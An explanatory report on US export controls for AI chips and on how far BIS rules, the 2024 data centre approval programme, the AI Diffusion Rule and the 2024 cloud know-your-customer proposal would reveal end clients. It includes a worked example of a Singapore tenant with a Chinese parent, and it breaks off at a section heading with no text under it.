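# Disclosure of supply chains and end-client identities for exported AI compute

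## How AI chips reach their users, and what governments ask to know

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. The United States applies them to AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and to the servers built around those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It released the first of them on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules mainly target China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their purpose as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for the most advanced AI models, military and civilian.

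Such rules are hard to apply without facts that officials in Washington cannot observe directly. Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and a customer on another continent can use them over a network without taking delivery. Private companies in several countries hold most of what is known about where the chips are, who supplied them and who uses the computing power, and each company has only part of it.

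### From the designer to the end client

Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 chip, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A server maker buys the finished chips and mounts, for example, eight of them in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Nvidia knows the server maker, and for a very large order it will often know the eventual buyer as well. For a few dozen servers sold through resellers, it may know only about its own sale to the server maker.

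The server maker sells directly to a data centre company or to a distributor. A distributor knows who placed the order and who paid, but may not know where the machine will run. An unknown delivery or installation address is among the "red flags" BIS published in May 2025, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reproduces in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Freight companies handle the goods in transit, and listing them as recipients can hide the real one. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran a Californian company, ALX Solutions, with routing chips to China through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the export papers named freight forwarders as the final recipients.

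When a server does arrive at a real data centre, the owner of the building supplies power, cooling and floor space, but often owns none of the machines. The owner knows its tenant and can measure the tenant's electricity use, but has no ordinary business reason to learn whose work the machines are doing. The tenant is often a cloud company, which rents out computing power by the hour ("infrastructure as a service"). The cloud company knows the name on the customer's account and the source of the payments, but usually doesn't know what the customer is running.

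The name on the account may also differ from that of the end client, the company or person that uses the computing power. The account holder may be a reseller or a subsidiary set up for the purpose. A subsidiary's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership, and several US rules depend on where that parent has its headquarters. Even a diligent seller can find this difficult to establish. Kharon, a firm that sells data for sanctions screening, quotes BIS on "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data".

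Each company in the supply chain knows the companies it contracts with directly, but it knows at most the name of a company three contracts away. The chip designer deals with the US government most directly, yet it is about as far from the end client as any company in the chain.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The US rules for exporting AI chips are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In *Steps for Using the EAR*, BIS lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

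For an AI chip, the answer to "what is it?" depends heavily on total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length gives a similar score whichever number format the seller advertises. At 16 bits, the H100 performs about half as many operations, 990 trillion per second, and 990 × 16 is 15,840. Regulators can add up TPP across chips, which makes it useful for quotas and thresholds. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates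 to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, so the conversion was evidently based on the H100 or a very similar chip.

US jurisdiction extends beyond the US border, which complicates the question "Where is it going?" BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the rules to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. The rules also cover foreign goods if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations. An H100 made in Taiwan might meet none of these criteria, but the foreign direct product rule still covers it because that rule applies to goods made abroad with US technology.

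For AI chips, the rule has two tests. The first concerns the item itself, which must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a factory that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. Nearly all makers of advanced chips use American tools, so AI chips almost always meet this requirement. The item must also appear on the list of controlled chips and computers. The second test concerns the destination, which can be "any location worldwide". BIS kept that scope in November 2026, when it formally withdrew most of the January 2025 rule.

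Only some transactions subject to the EAR require a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the other facts of the transaction, and the recipient's identity can be decisive. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. This applies wherever the recipient itself is located, so a seller needs a licence to supply a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

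On paper, the obligations under US law also continue after resale and can apply for a server's whole working life. Shipping a server from Malaysia to Indonesia is a re-export, and sending it to China by way of Malaysia counts as sending it to China. A server that stays where it is can also need a new licence if its user or use changes, because the EAR treat such a change within one country as an "in-country transfer".

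US law authorises BIS to investigate abroad, to require information from people there, and to carry out post-shipment verification, which involves visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter declared. But the same regulations commit its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. BIS can therefore claim jurisdiction over a server in Johor without having the power to enter the building that houses it.

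### What a seller has to know

Licence requirements based on the type of chip and the country of destination apply regardless of what the seller knew. The same is true of the requirements for sales to anyone on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. End-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for, generally apply only to a party with "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

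"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech because it includes having reason to know. Since 1996 the definition has covered "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. BIS infers such awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them, so a distributor cannot protect itself by declining to ask who owns a suspicious customer.

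The wider part of the definition has seldom decided cases against companies, but that seems to be changing. In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software settled with BIS and the Justice Department over exports to a Chinese entity, for $95 million in administrative penalties and $45 million in forfeitures. Morgan Lewis calls it the first corporate penalty of its kind based on reason to know.

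Under BIS guidance, a seller may generally accept what a customer tells it and need not verify it unless there are red flags. The red flags BIS listed in May 2025 include cases where the seller cannot determine where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, where a data centre cannot affirm that it has the power and cooling for the chips, and where a cloud company cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also recommends closer scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

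This is in effect an indirect disclosure rule. A seller that ships without finding out who owns a foreign customer takes on the legal risk, so sellers ask, even though the rule doesn't order the customer to tell them. The answers come from the customer, which has the most reason to distort them. Morgan Lewis warns clients against "false comfort" in standard clauses and self-certifications, and concedes that many of companies' risk judgments will turn out wrong.

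The risk extends beyond sellers because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing of a violation connected with it. This can apply to banks that lend against servers and to data centres that house them, so they have their own reasons to want the paperwork.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

These rules all apply to items that change hands. When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results. For nearly eighteen years, BIS held that such a service was not an export.

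The position goes back to October 2008, when a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, which pools scattered machines over the internet. The company explained that a provider could not see the programs its customers ran. BIS (2009) replied that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider was therefore not the exporter of whatever data the customer produced, and it had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

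BIS attached exceptions. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would still be an export. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons. But few providers would find this out without a duty to ask.

The letter also covers a lesser question, about computers that had been exported on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. The company argued that cloud software constantly shifts work among machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS accepted this and held that the condition did not apply where it was impossible to tell individual systems apart.

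BIS reaffirmed its 2009 reasoning in the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). In that case, foreign customers sent data to software on a US server and received processed data back. They did not download the software, and BIS found that it had not been exported. Both letters responded to particular companies' circumstances, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Neither letter concerned AI chips, which came under export controls only in 2022.

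The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not bar a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips themselves would have needed a licence. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in a third country. The January 2025 rule tried to close this gap, and its withdrawal appeared to reopen it, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. BIS warned in May 2025 that training AI models for parties in China could fall under the controls on weapons and military intelligence, which also depend on knowledge. It did not issue a general rule on remote access until November 2026. That rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that they will provide large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters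 or parents. Because the rule applies to the chips, the old view of the rental service still partly holds.

### Who tells what to whom

Governments and sellers seek three kinds of information. Supply-chain information covers which companies the hardware passed through and where it ended up. End use is the purpose of the computing, such as weather forecasting or training a model for an army. The end client is whoever uses the computing power. Having one kind of information does not guarantee having the others. Inspectors could match every serial number in a data centre to its invoice without learning who rents the machines, and a cloud company with faultless customer records may be using smuggled servers.

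The information also travels in different directions. Most of it goes from customer to seller, as part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. BIS's advice of May 2025, which Wiley summarised in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, was to obtain a certificate with details of all parties to the transaction, and a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there. Such papers normally stay in the seller's files unless investigators demand them. (A US proposal of 2024 would have put a duty to identify foreign customers on cloud companies too.)

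A company's disclosures to the exporting government are more formal, and are made in licence applications and any reports the licence later requires. A false statement in these documents deceives the government itself. Officials learn more this way, but only what the company has learned from its own customers.

Governments can also deal with each other directly. Under the January 2025 rule, a country could have doubled its quota, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States certain assurances. Unlike a seller, a host government can compel answers on its own territory. But it may also benefit from the data centre's success, which would give it a reason not to ask too hard.

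Partner states, meaning those that buy the chips or host the data centres on terms agreed with Washington, tend to object on grounds of sovereignty and reciprocity. Sovereignty here means a state's claim to decide who may inspect premises and question companies on its soil, and whose law governs those companies' customer records. Reciprocity is the expectation that a state which supplies information or polices US rules will get something comparable in return, whether a dependable supply of chips, treatment equal to that of other partners, or information.

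US officials have acknowledged part of the second complaint. When they withdrew the January 2025 rule, they said it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon. The EAR do less to address concerns about sovereignty. Companies must comply with both the EAR and local law, even if the two conflict, for instance over disclosing a customer's name.

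## Approved data centres and the attempts at worldwide licensing, 2024 to 2026

Most of what sellers learn about their foreign customers stays in the sellers' files. Between October 2024 and March 2026, the US government designed three schemes that would have given it more of this information: an approval programme for data centres, a worldwide licensing system usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, and a draft replacement for that system. No data centre is publicly known to have gained approval under any of them. The schemes still show how much the government thought it could ask of foreign companies, though little of it concerned the people who rent the chips.

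### The approval programme of October 2024

A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has approved in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a separate licence each time. BIS had long run such a programme for companies in China and India, including Samsung and SK Hynix chip factories. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended it to data centres from 2 October 2024, under the name Data Center Validated End User. The extension covered every country for which AI chips then needed a licence, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, except those under arms embargoes.

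Applying was voluntary. A data centre that BIS turned down faced no new restrictions and could still receive chips under ordinary licences. Approval was meant to make deliveries quicker and more predictable, but the application was long.

The applicant had to describe its structure, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business it did with governments or armed forces. It had to report its dealings with companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. It also had to explain why it needed the chips and give the address of every site where it would use them.

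The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked for a list of current and potential customers, "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". A data centre in a country that protects customers' names by law could therefore omit the list and still apply. The request for potential customers was unusually broad, since it would have shown a foreign government the company's sales prospects. When they announced the programme, BIS officials named "end customers" among the factors they would weigh.

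The questions about suppliers were stricter still. Applicants needed a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. Taken literally, the requirement would have excluded much ordinary electrical and network hardware. Three months later, BIS narrowed it to particular kinds of equipment.

On security, the applicant described its guards, cybersecurity, network suppliers and rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. It also submitted a "technology control plan" showing how much computing power each intended use required. Officials could have used the plan to ask whether a data centre that proposed to run a hospital group's software, for example, needed ten thousand chips.

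An approved data centre then had to report twice a year. Each report was to cover, "as appropriate":

- the AI chips and other eligible items in stock
- the dates on which they arrived, and who received them
- how the data centre was using its computing power
- its current customers, with a description of what each one did with the service

Companies that re-exported chips to an approved data centre had to file their own half-yearly reports of quantities and values, which BIS could have compared with the data centre's reports. The data centre also had to tell BIS promptly about any important change to the facts in its application.

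Every applicant signed an agreement to let US officials visit and review its compliance, because BIS had no power to enter buildings abroad. A company's consent doesn't bind its host government, so BIS also sought assurances from that government about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself, and officials would also consider how well the country ran its own export controls. The rule contained no model text for the assurances, so their content had to be negotiated.

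### How far the customer list would have reached

The half-yearly report is the most direct disclosure of customers in any of the three schemes. BIS would have received names and uses whether or not it suspected anything.

The report would still have missed some end clients. The data centre had to list its own customers, but not those customers' customers or the ultimate parent of each customer. If a cloud company rented the whole building, the report might have contained only that company's name and a general description of its business. A customer that arrived and left between two reports might not have been listed among the "current" ones.

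BIS could have closed some of these gaps through the conditions in individual approval letters. Its examples of such conditions included a ban on access for people working for "entities and/or countries of concern", and a ceiling on the computing power such entities could receive. A data centre can't enforce either condition without identifying its users. The quality of that information would have depended on how well the data centre questioned its tenants, and on whether US officials visited often enough to notice inadequate checks.

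BIS expected only ten applications. The list of approved companies it published with the rule contained the old entries for China and India but no data centres. Exporters could use the programme only for companies on that list, so BIS could hardly have kept a usable approval secret. The large shipments to the Gulf that Washington permitted went ahead under individual licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

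The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS now required a licence to send AI chips to any country, with exceptions for sales it considered safe. One of its stated reasons was to gain "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced AI models.

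Commentators described the rule as dividing the world into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier held Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, for which the existing near-ban continued. All other countries were in the middle tier.

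A buyer outside the bottom tier had up to five routes to the chips, and BIS would have learned something different from each. In the table, one H100 counts as about 15,800 TPP.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | What BIS would have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for allies | Companies based and located in the top tier | None | For purchases totalling 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), a one-time certificate from the chips' owner |
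| Exception for small orders | Direct buyers outside the bottom tier | 26.9 million TPP a year for each owner (about 1,700 H100s) | A certificate that the owner was within the limit, and notice of shipments above 3.2 million TPP |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle tier | 790 million TPP for the whole country through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | A licence application with a firm purchase order |
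| National approval | Data centre companies based outside the bottom tier | For each company in each country, 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | A full application with a customer list, then half-yearly counts of chips |
| Universal approval | Data centre companies based in the top tier | 25 per cent of the company's AI computing power outside the top tier, and 7 per cent in any one country there | A full application without a customer list, then half-yearly counts of chips |

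American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

National and universal approval replaced the single approval of October 2024. Chips that went to an approved company did not count against the country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Every chip licensed to ABC counts against its country's cap until ABC is approved and gets its own allowance. By 2027 that allowance would have been more than six times the cap for all the country's unapproved buyers together. BIS wrote that the country caps would encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval.

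The company caps were meant to keep foreign data centres roughly a year behind the size of computing cluster that BIS thought necessary for training the most advanced models. This helps explain why the rule required closer counting of chips than of tenants. BIS was mainly worried about where very large clusters were located, and it placed no new restrictions on access to finished AI models over the internet.

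### Conditions for approved companies

Several companies may share the running of a data centre, so BIS required the owner of the chips to apply and to name the others. If a different company operated the chips, it needed approval too. This was an improvement on records that stop at the buyer, because it would have put the main companies in the data centre on record.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in a supplement to the EAR. A company had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced network equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. It also could not use equipment or services that the US telecommunications regulator lists as security risks. It had to notify the US government of joint ventures with companies from the bottom tier and report ownership stakes and debts that those companies held, apart from very small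 holdings in some publicly traded companies.

The company and its chip supplier had to agree a delivery security plan that recorded who had custody of the goods at each stage. They had to inspect the chips on arrival, and the company had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering. Smugglers redirect servers between the seller's warehouse and the declared data centre, and these duties covered that part of the supply chain.

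Inside the data centre, the requirements followed FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows, and either guards had to patrol around the clock or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. The company also needed procedures to "prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not specify seizure by whom. On a plain reading, the phrase could include confiscation by the host government, which would have required a company from that country to plan against its own government.

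Twice a year the company had to account for its AI chips by site and type, including any it had bought but not installed and any that had failed or been resold. It had to keep records for five years, give them to BIS on request and cooperate with audits of its records and buildings. Every year an accredited outside assessor had to certify that the company met the security standard. The assessor would have examined locks, networks and procedures, but would have had no particular reason to check whether the names in the customer records were genuine.

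For national approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* also required applicants to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, and it suggested using "ping times" to nearby secure servers. A secure server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the round trip is at most 200 kilometres and the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. This test can detect whether someone has moved a server to another country, but it gives no information about the person using it.

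### What BIS would have learned about end clients

The same supplement reduced the number of applicants that had to disclose their customers. In October 2024, every data centre that sought approval had to provide a list of current and potential customers. From January 2025, only applicants for national approval had to do so. The big American cloud companies, the obvious candidates for universal approval, could therefore have built data centres across the middle tier without providing such a list when they applied.

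They would still have had some duties to BIS on this subject. The conditions required every approved company to carry out "end user due diligence", and BIS could demand the records. The company also had to refuse certain work, such as training the most advanced models for a customer headquartered outside the top tier without BIS's permission, or letting military or intelligence bodies from the bottom tier use the chips. But the half-yearly report required by these conditions covered chips and not customers, so BIS would usually have learned an end client's name only if it had a reason to ask.

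One defence of this choice is that the largest cloud companies have millions of customers, and BIS, a small agency, could have made little use of a full list. BIS also had more leverage over an American company, which it can investigate at home, than over a newly founded data centre operator abroad. But a false identity is easier to miss among so many customers, and the companies excused from the list were likely to own the most chips.

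BIS would have learned less about users through the other routes. The small-order certificate covered only how much computing power the buyer had received. An ordinary licence application identified the buyer, but the buyer's tenants might be unknown or not yet signed up. An ally's certificate included a promise not to rent companies from outside the top tier enough computing power to train a controlled model. It was up to the chips' owner to know where its customers came from.

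BIS would probably have learned much of what it wanted to know about locations and owners. It would still have depended on cloud companies' own checks for rented computing power.

### Objections from Europe and the American answer

The tiers divided the European Union. Ten member states were in the top tier, and 17, including Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal, were in the middle one. The European Commission's heads of technology and trade policy responded the same day. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Evertiq reported that the two also looked for a way to keep a secure transatlantic supply chain.

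Members of the European Parliament raised the effect on the single market, within which goods and services are supposed to move freely. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records their complaint, in a question to the Commission, that the American decision divided member states into different tiers. To buy chips under the exception for allies, a German company would have had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them to a company in Poland without BIS's approval. It would also have had to promise not to rent a Polish company enough computing power to train a model of the most advanced kind. EU law treats both as ordinary business between member states.

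In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) feared that the rule would harm Poland's digitalisation strategy to 2035. It expected the rule to make leading companies from top-tier countries less likely to build data centres in middle-tier ones, and to cause tension between EU members with unequal access to chips.

The Biden administration had given its answer when it released the rule, based on how many chips buyers could obtain. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were small enough to need no licence. It added that approved national companies could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, and that a government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls, energy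 policy and technology security with Washington's.

For a small country with modest plans, this was a fair answer. It did little to address the complaint about the single market, which did not depend on the size of the caps. It also created a political difficulty for middle-tier governments, because a company could gain national approval only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Each of the 17 EU members would have had to negotiate separately over a matter that affected trade within the Union, and either side could later have ended the arrangement, putting the approvals of that member's companies at risk.

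European officials' public objections were about access and equal treatment. In its statement, the Commission did not object to customer lists, audits or American site visits, perhaps because the caps were more urgent and the disclosure conditions would have bound only companies that chose to apply. European companies never had to find out whether those conditions would conflict with their duties of confidentiality.

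### Non-enforcement and the EU's promise on security

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. By then, the Trump administration had adopted the main complaint of the middle-tier countries, that the rule demoted friendly countries.

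The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains the conditions for approved companies, was still in the published regulations in late August 2026. BIS had announced more than a year earlier that it would not enforce the approval system, but foreign data centres could still look up detailed instructions for joining it.

Meanwhile the EU accepted a general version of the security bargain. In their joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States said that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. The EU also planned to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make such exports easier once the requirements were in place.

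The statement treated the EU as a single buyer, which dealt with the Commission's objection to the tiers. In return, the EU committed to follow security standards that Washington writes and can change. However, the statement did not require European data centres to name their customers or admit American inspectors, and it set out both sides' intentions without binding them in law. Its usefulness for learning about end clients would have depended entirely on the requirements the two sides later agreed.

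### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, the press reported on a draft rule that appeared to be the promised replacement. It would again have applied licensing worldwide, with stricter requirements for larger numbers of chips. Purchases of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received a light review. Larger buyers would have had to disclose information about their business and might have had to accept inspections. Above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to hold talks with the US government.

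A GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100, so the light-review limit would have equalled at least 2,000 H100s, close to the 1,700 that BIS had exempted in January 2025. At the upper end, 200,000 GB300s would equal at least 400,000 H100s, more than an approved national company could have installed under the AI Diffusion Rule even by 2027. The Trump administration was thus prepared to deal with companies alone at a scale for which the Biden administration had also wanted the host state's agreement.

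Scaling the duties in this way appeals to partner states because a Polish data centre and a German one of the same size could expect similar questions. It also uses officials' time sensibly. But a buyer who wants to avoid questions can order through several small companies, each below the limit, and a light review is likely to miss the common owner or tenant behind them. The AI Diffusion Rule at least counted each owner's small purchases from all sellers over a calendar year, although an owner with several companies might still have gone undetected.

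For the large middle band, the effect would have depended on what "disclosure" meant. A buyer can describe its finances, owners and business plan in detail without naming the companies that will rent its machines. Inspectors could have looked for those names in the data centre's contracts, but the reported draft allowed for inspections without making them routine. On the reported terms, BIS would have had grounds to ask about end clients in most commercially important projects, but it would have been less certain of an answer than under the half-yearly customer reports of October 2024.

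The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days of the reports. It had never taken effect, so no data centre could apply under it.

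## Identifying cloud customers: the US proposal of 2024

All three licensing schemes relied on cloud companies to find out who their customers were, a step the Commerce Department had already tried to regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the department proposed that January, would have required American cloud companies to identify every foreign customer and report those training very large AI models.

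The rules were originally aimed at foreign hackers, who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. In January 2021 President Trump responded by ordering Commerce to write KYC rules for cloud companies, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added foreign resellers and AI training. The proposal was therefore not part of the EAR, and a cloud company could keep serving a customer it identified as Chinese. Commerce could separately have banned or restricted accounts for particular countries or persons if it found that they were using American servers for cyberattacks.

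The duties would have fallen on American companies that rent out computing power, including their foreign branches, and on American resellers. BIS estimated their number at between 25 and 1,837. The proposal excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, as companies had asked in earlier comments. It also would not have covered a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them out.

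### What the cloud company would have asked

The cloud company first had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the other duties did not apply. If not, it had to collect the following:

- the customer's legal name and any trading names and, for a company, the jurisdiction where it was registered
- its address, and the places from which it would use the service
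- the source of payment, down to the card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times
- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners

BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought that checking them would be too burdensome.

The cloud company then had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, and it could check riskier customers more closely. It had to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It also needed procedures for failed checks, covering when to refuse an account, allow limited use during further checks, or close the account. It had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

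BIS estimated that these checks would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39 for each new account. In that time, a manager could compare a registration certificate with a public register, but could hardly trace an owner through several offshore companies.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the customer, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. BIS did not define substantial control and asked the public what it should mean. Because only individuals could be beneficial owners, the required information did not include the name of a parent company. A cloud company could therefore have completed this file correctly without learning where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is the fact that matters most under the EAR.

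### What would have reached the government

The cloud company would have kept most of the customer information. BIS would have received a yearly certificate and reports on large training runs.

The cloud company had to describe in the certificate how it verified identities and how it detected cyberattacks and large training runs. It had to give its total number of customers, list its foreign resellers, and explain what it was doing about each foreign account it could not verify. It also had to confirm that it had reviewed and updated its procedures. BIS could then assess the company's compliance and request an audit. The certificate contained no list of customers, unlike the half-yearly reports that BIS designed later in 2024 for approved data centres.

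The proposal required a cloud company to file a report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was using, or could use, its service to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owners. It also had to give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of chip, and describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft. "Knowledge" had the same wide meaning as in the EAR, so a company that rented out tens of thousands of chips for months could not easily have claimed ignorance.

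BIS still had to decide which models counted. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models trained on a very large cluster. At 40 per cent of an H100's top 16-bit speed, a training run would need about 2.9 million chip-days to reach it, or roughly 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Only the largest customers would therefore have appeared in these reports.

A foreign reseller opens an account with an American cloud company and rents the capacity to others. The proposal would have required each reseller to run the same identity checks, and the American company to make sure that it did. BIS could have demanded a copy of the reseller's written procedures within ten days. If the American company knew that a reseller had failed to correct its faults, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The reseller would have reported large training runs to the American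 company, which would have had to forward the reports to BIS, but the reseller would have kept the names of its other customers to itself.

### A Singapore tenant with a Chinese parent

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 2,000 H100s from an American cloud company. A Shenzhen company owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which owns all the shares of the Singapore company. The founder of the Shenzhen company holds 30 per cent of it, and no other investor holds more than 10 per cent.

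| Check | What it reveals | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Name and registration | A genuine Singapore company, its directors and its direct shareholder | At the first holding company, whose owners may not appear in any public register |
| Source of payment | A Singapore bank account in the tenant's name | At that account, which the parent can fill with a loan or new share capital |
| Internet addresses | Chinese addresses, if engineers log in directly from Shenzhen | At the Singapore office, if they connect through it |
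| Beneficial owner | The founder, if the tenant hands over papers for the whole chain | At the founder's name, since the parent's name is not required |
| Training report | The tenant, its owners and the size of the run | Below the threshold, which 2,000 chips would take about four years to reach |
| Yearly certificate | One more customer in the total | Before any name |

The check on beneficial owners comes closest to finding the parent, but it could easily fail. The founder's 30 per cent passes undiluted through the holding companies because each owns all of the next. If an outside investor bought 20 per cent of one of them, the usual method of multiplying stakes would put the founder's share of the tenant at 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 per cent. The founder would then count as a beneficial owner only through substantial control, and the tenant could instead name its managing director in Singapore,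 who does run the company from day to day.

Nobody in this example has forged a document. A careful cloud company could still find the parent by asking for a chart of the whole group and refusing the account without one. The proposal's risk-based approach would have allowed this, but the company would have had to do more than the minimum and might have lost a large customer to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

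If the tenant rented through a reseller in Malaysia, the American company might know only the reseller's name and procedures. If the tenant rented from a Singaporean company that owned its chips, the proposal would have imposed no duty on anyone.

### The model taken from banking

The National Law Review compared the proposed programme to banks' KYC records. American banks have had to run customer identification programmes since 2003. Since 2018 they have also had to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts, with the same 25 per cent threshold. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the bank regulators, would extend customer identification requirements to companies that issue digital tokens for payments.

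Banks have stricter duties in several respects than the proposal would give cloud companies. They must collect an identification number and keep identity records for five years after an account closes. They must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, whereas BIS only asked for comments on whether cloud companies should have to report warning signs. Government examiners regularly inspect banks' compliance.

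Banks also learn much more about a customer after the account is open than cloud companies do. With each payment, a bank can see where the customer's money comes from or where it goes, and can compare this with what the customer said about its business. A cloud company can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it usually can't see what the customer is running on them.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) recommended focusing instead on developers of the most advanced models. A threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time, would identify these developers and exempt other customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers under a scheme designed with the industry, and the US government would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

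This makes better use of limited staff than spending 20 minutes on every foreign account. A cloud company with a few dozen very large customers could trace who owns each one. As with limits on chip purchases, a customer could stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, and only someone with access to all their records would notice. The call for international agreement addresses another gap, because a scheme limited to American providers gives customers a reason to use foreign ones.

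### Objections from industry and over privacy

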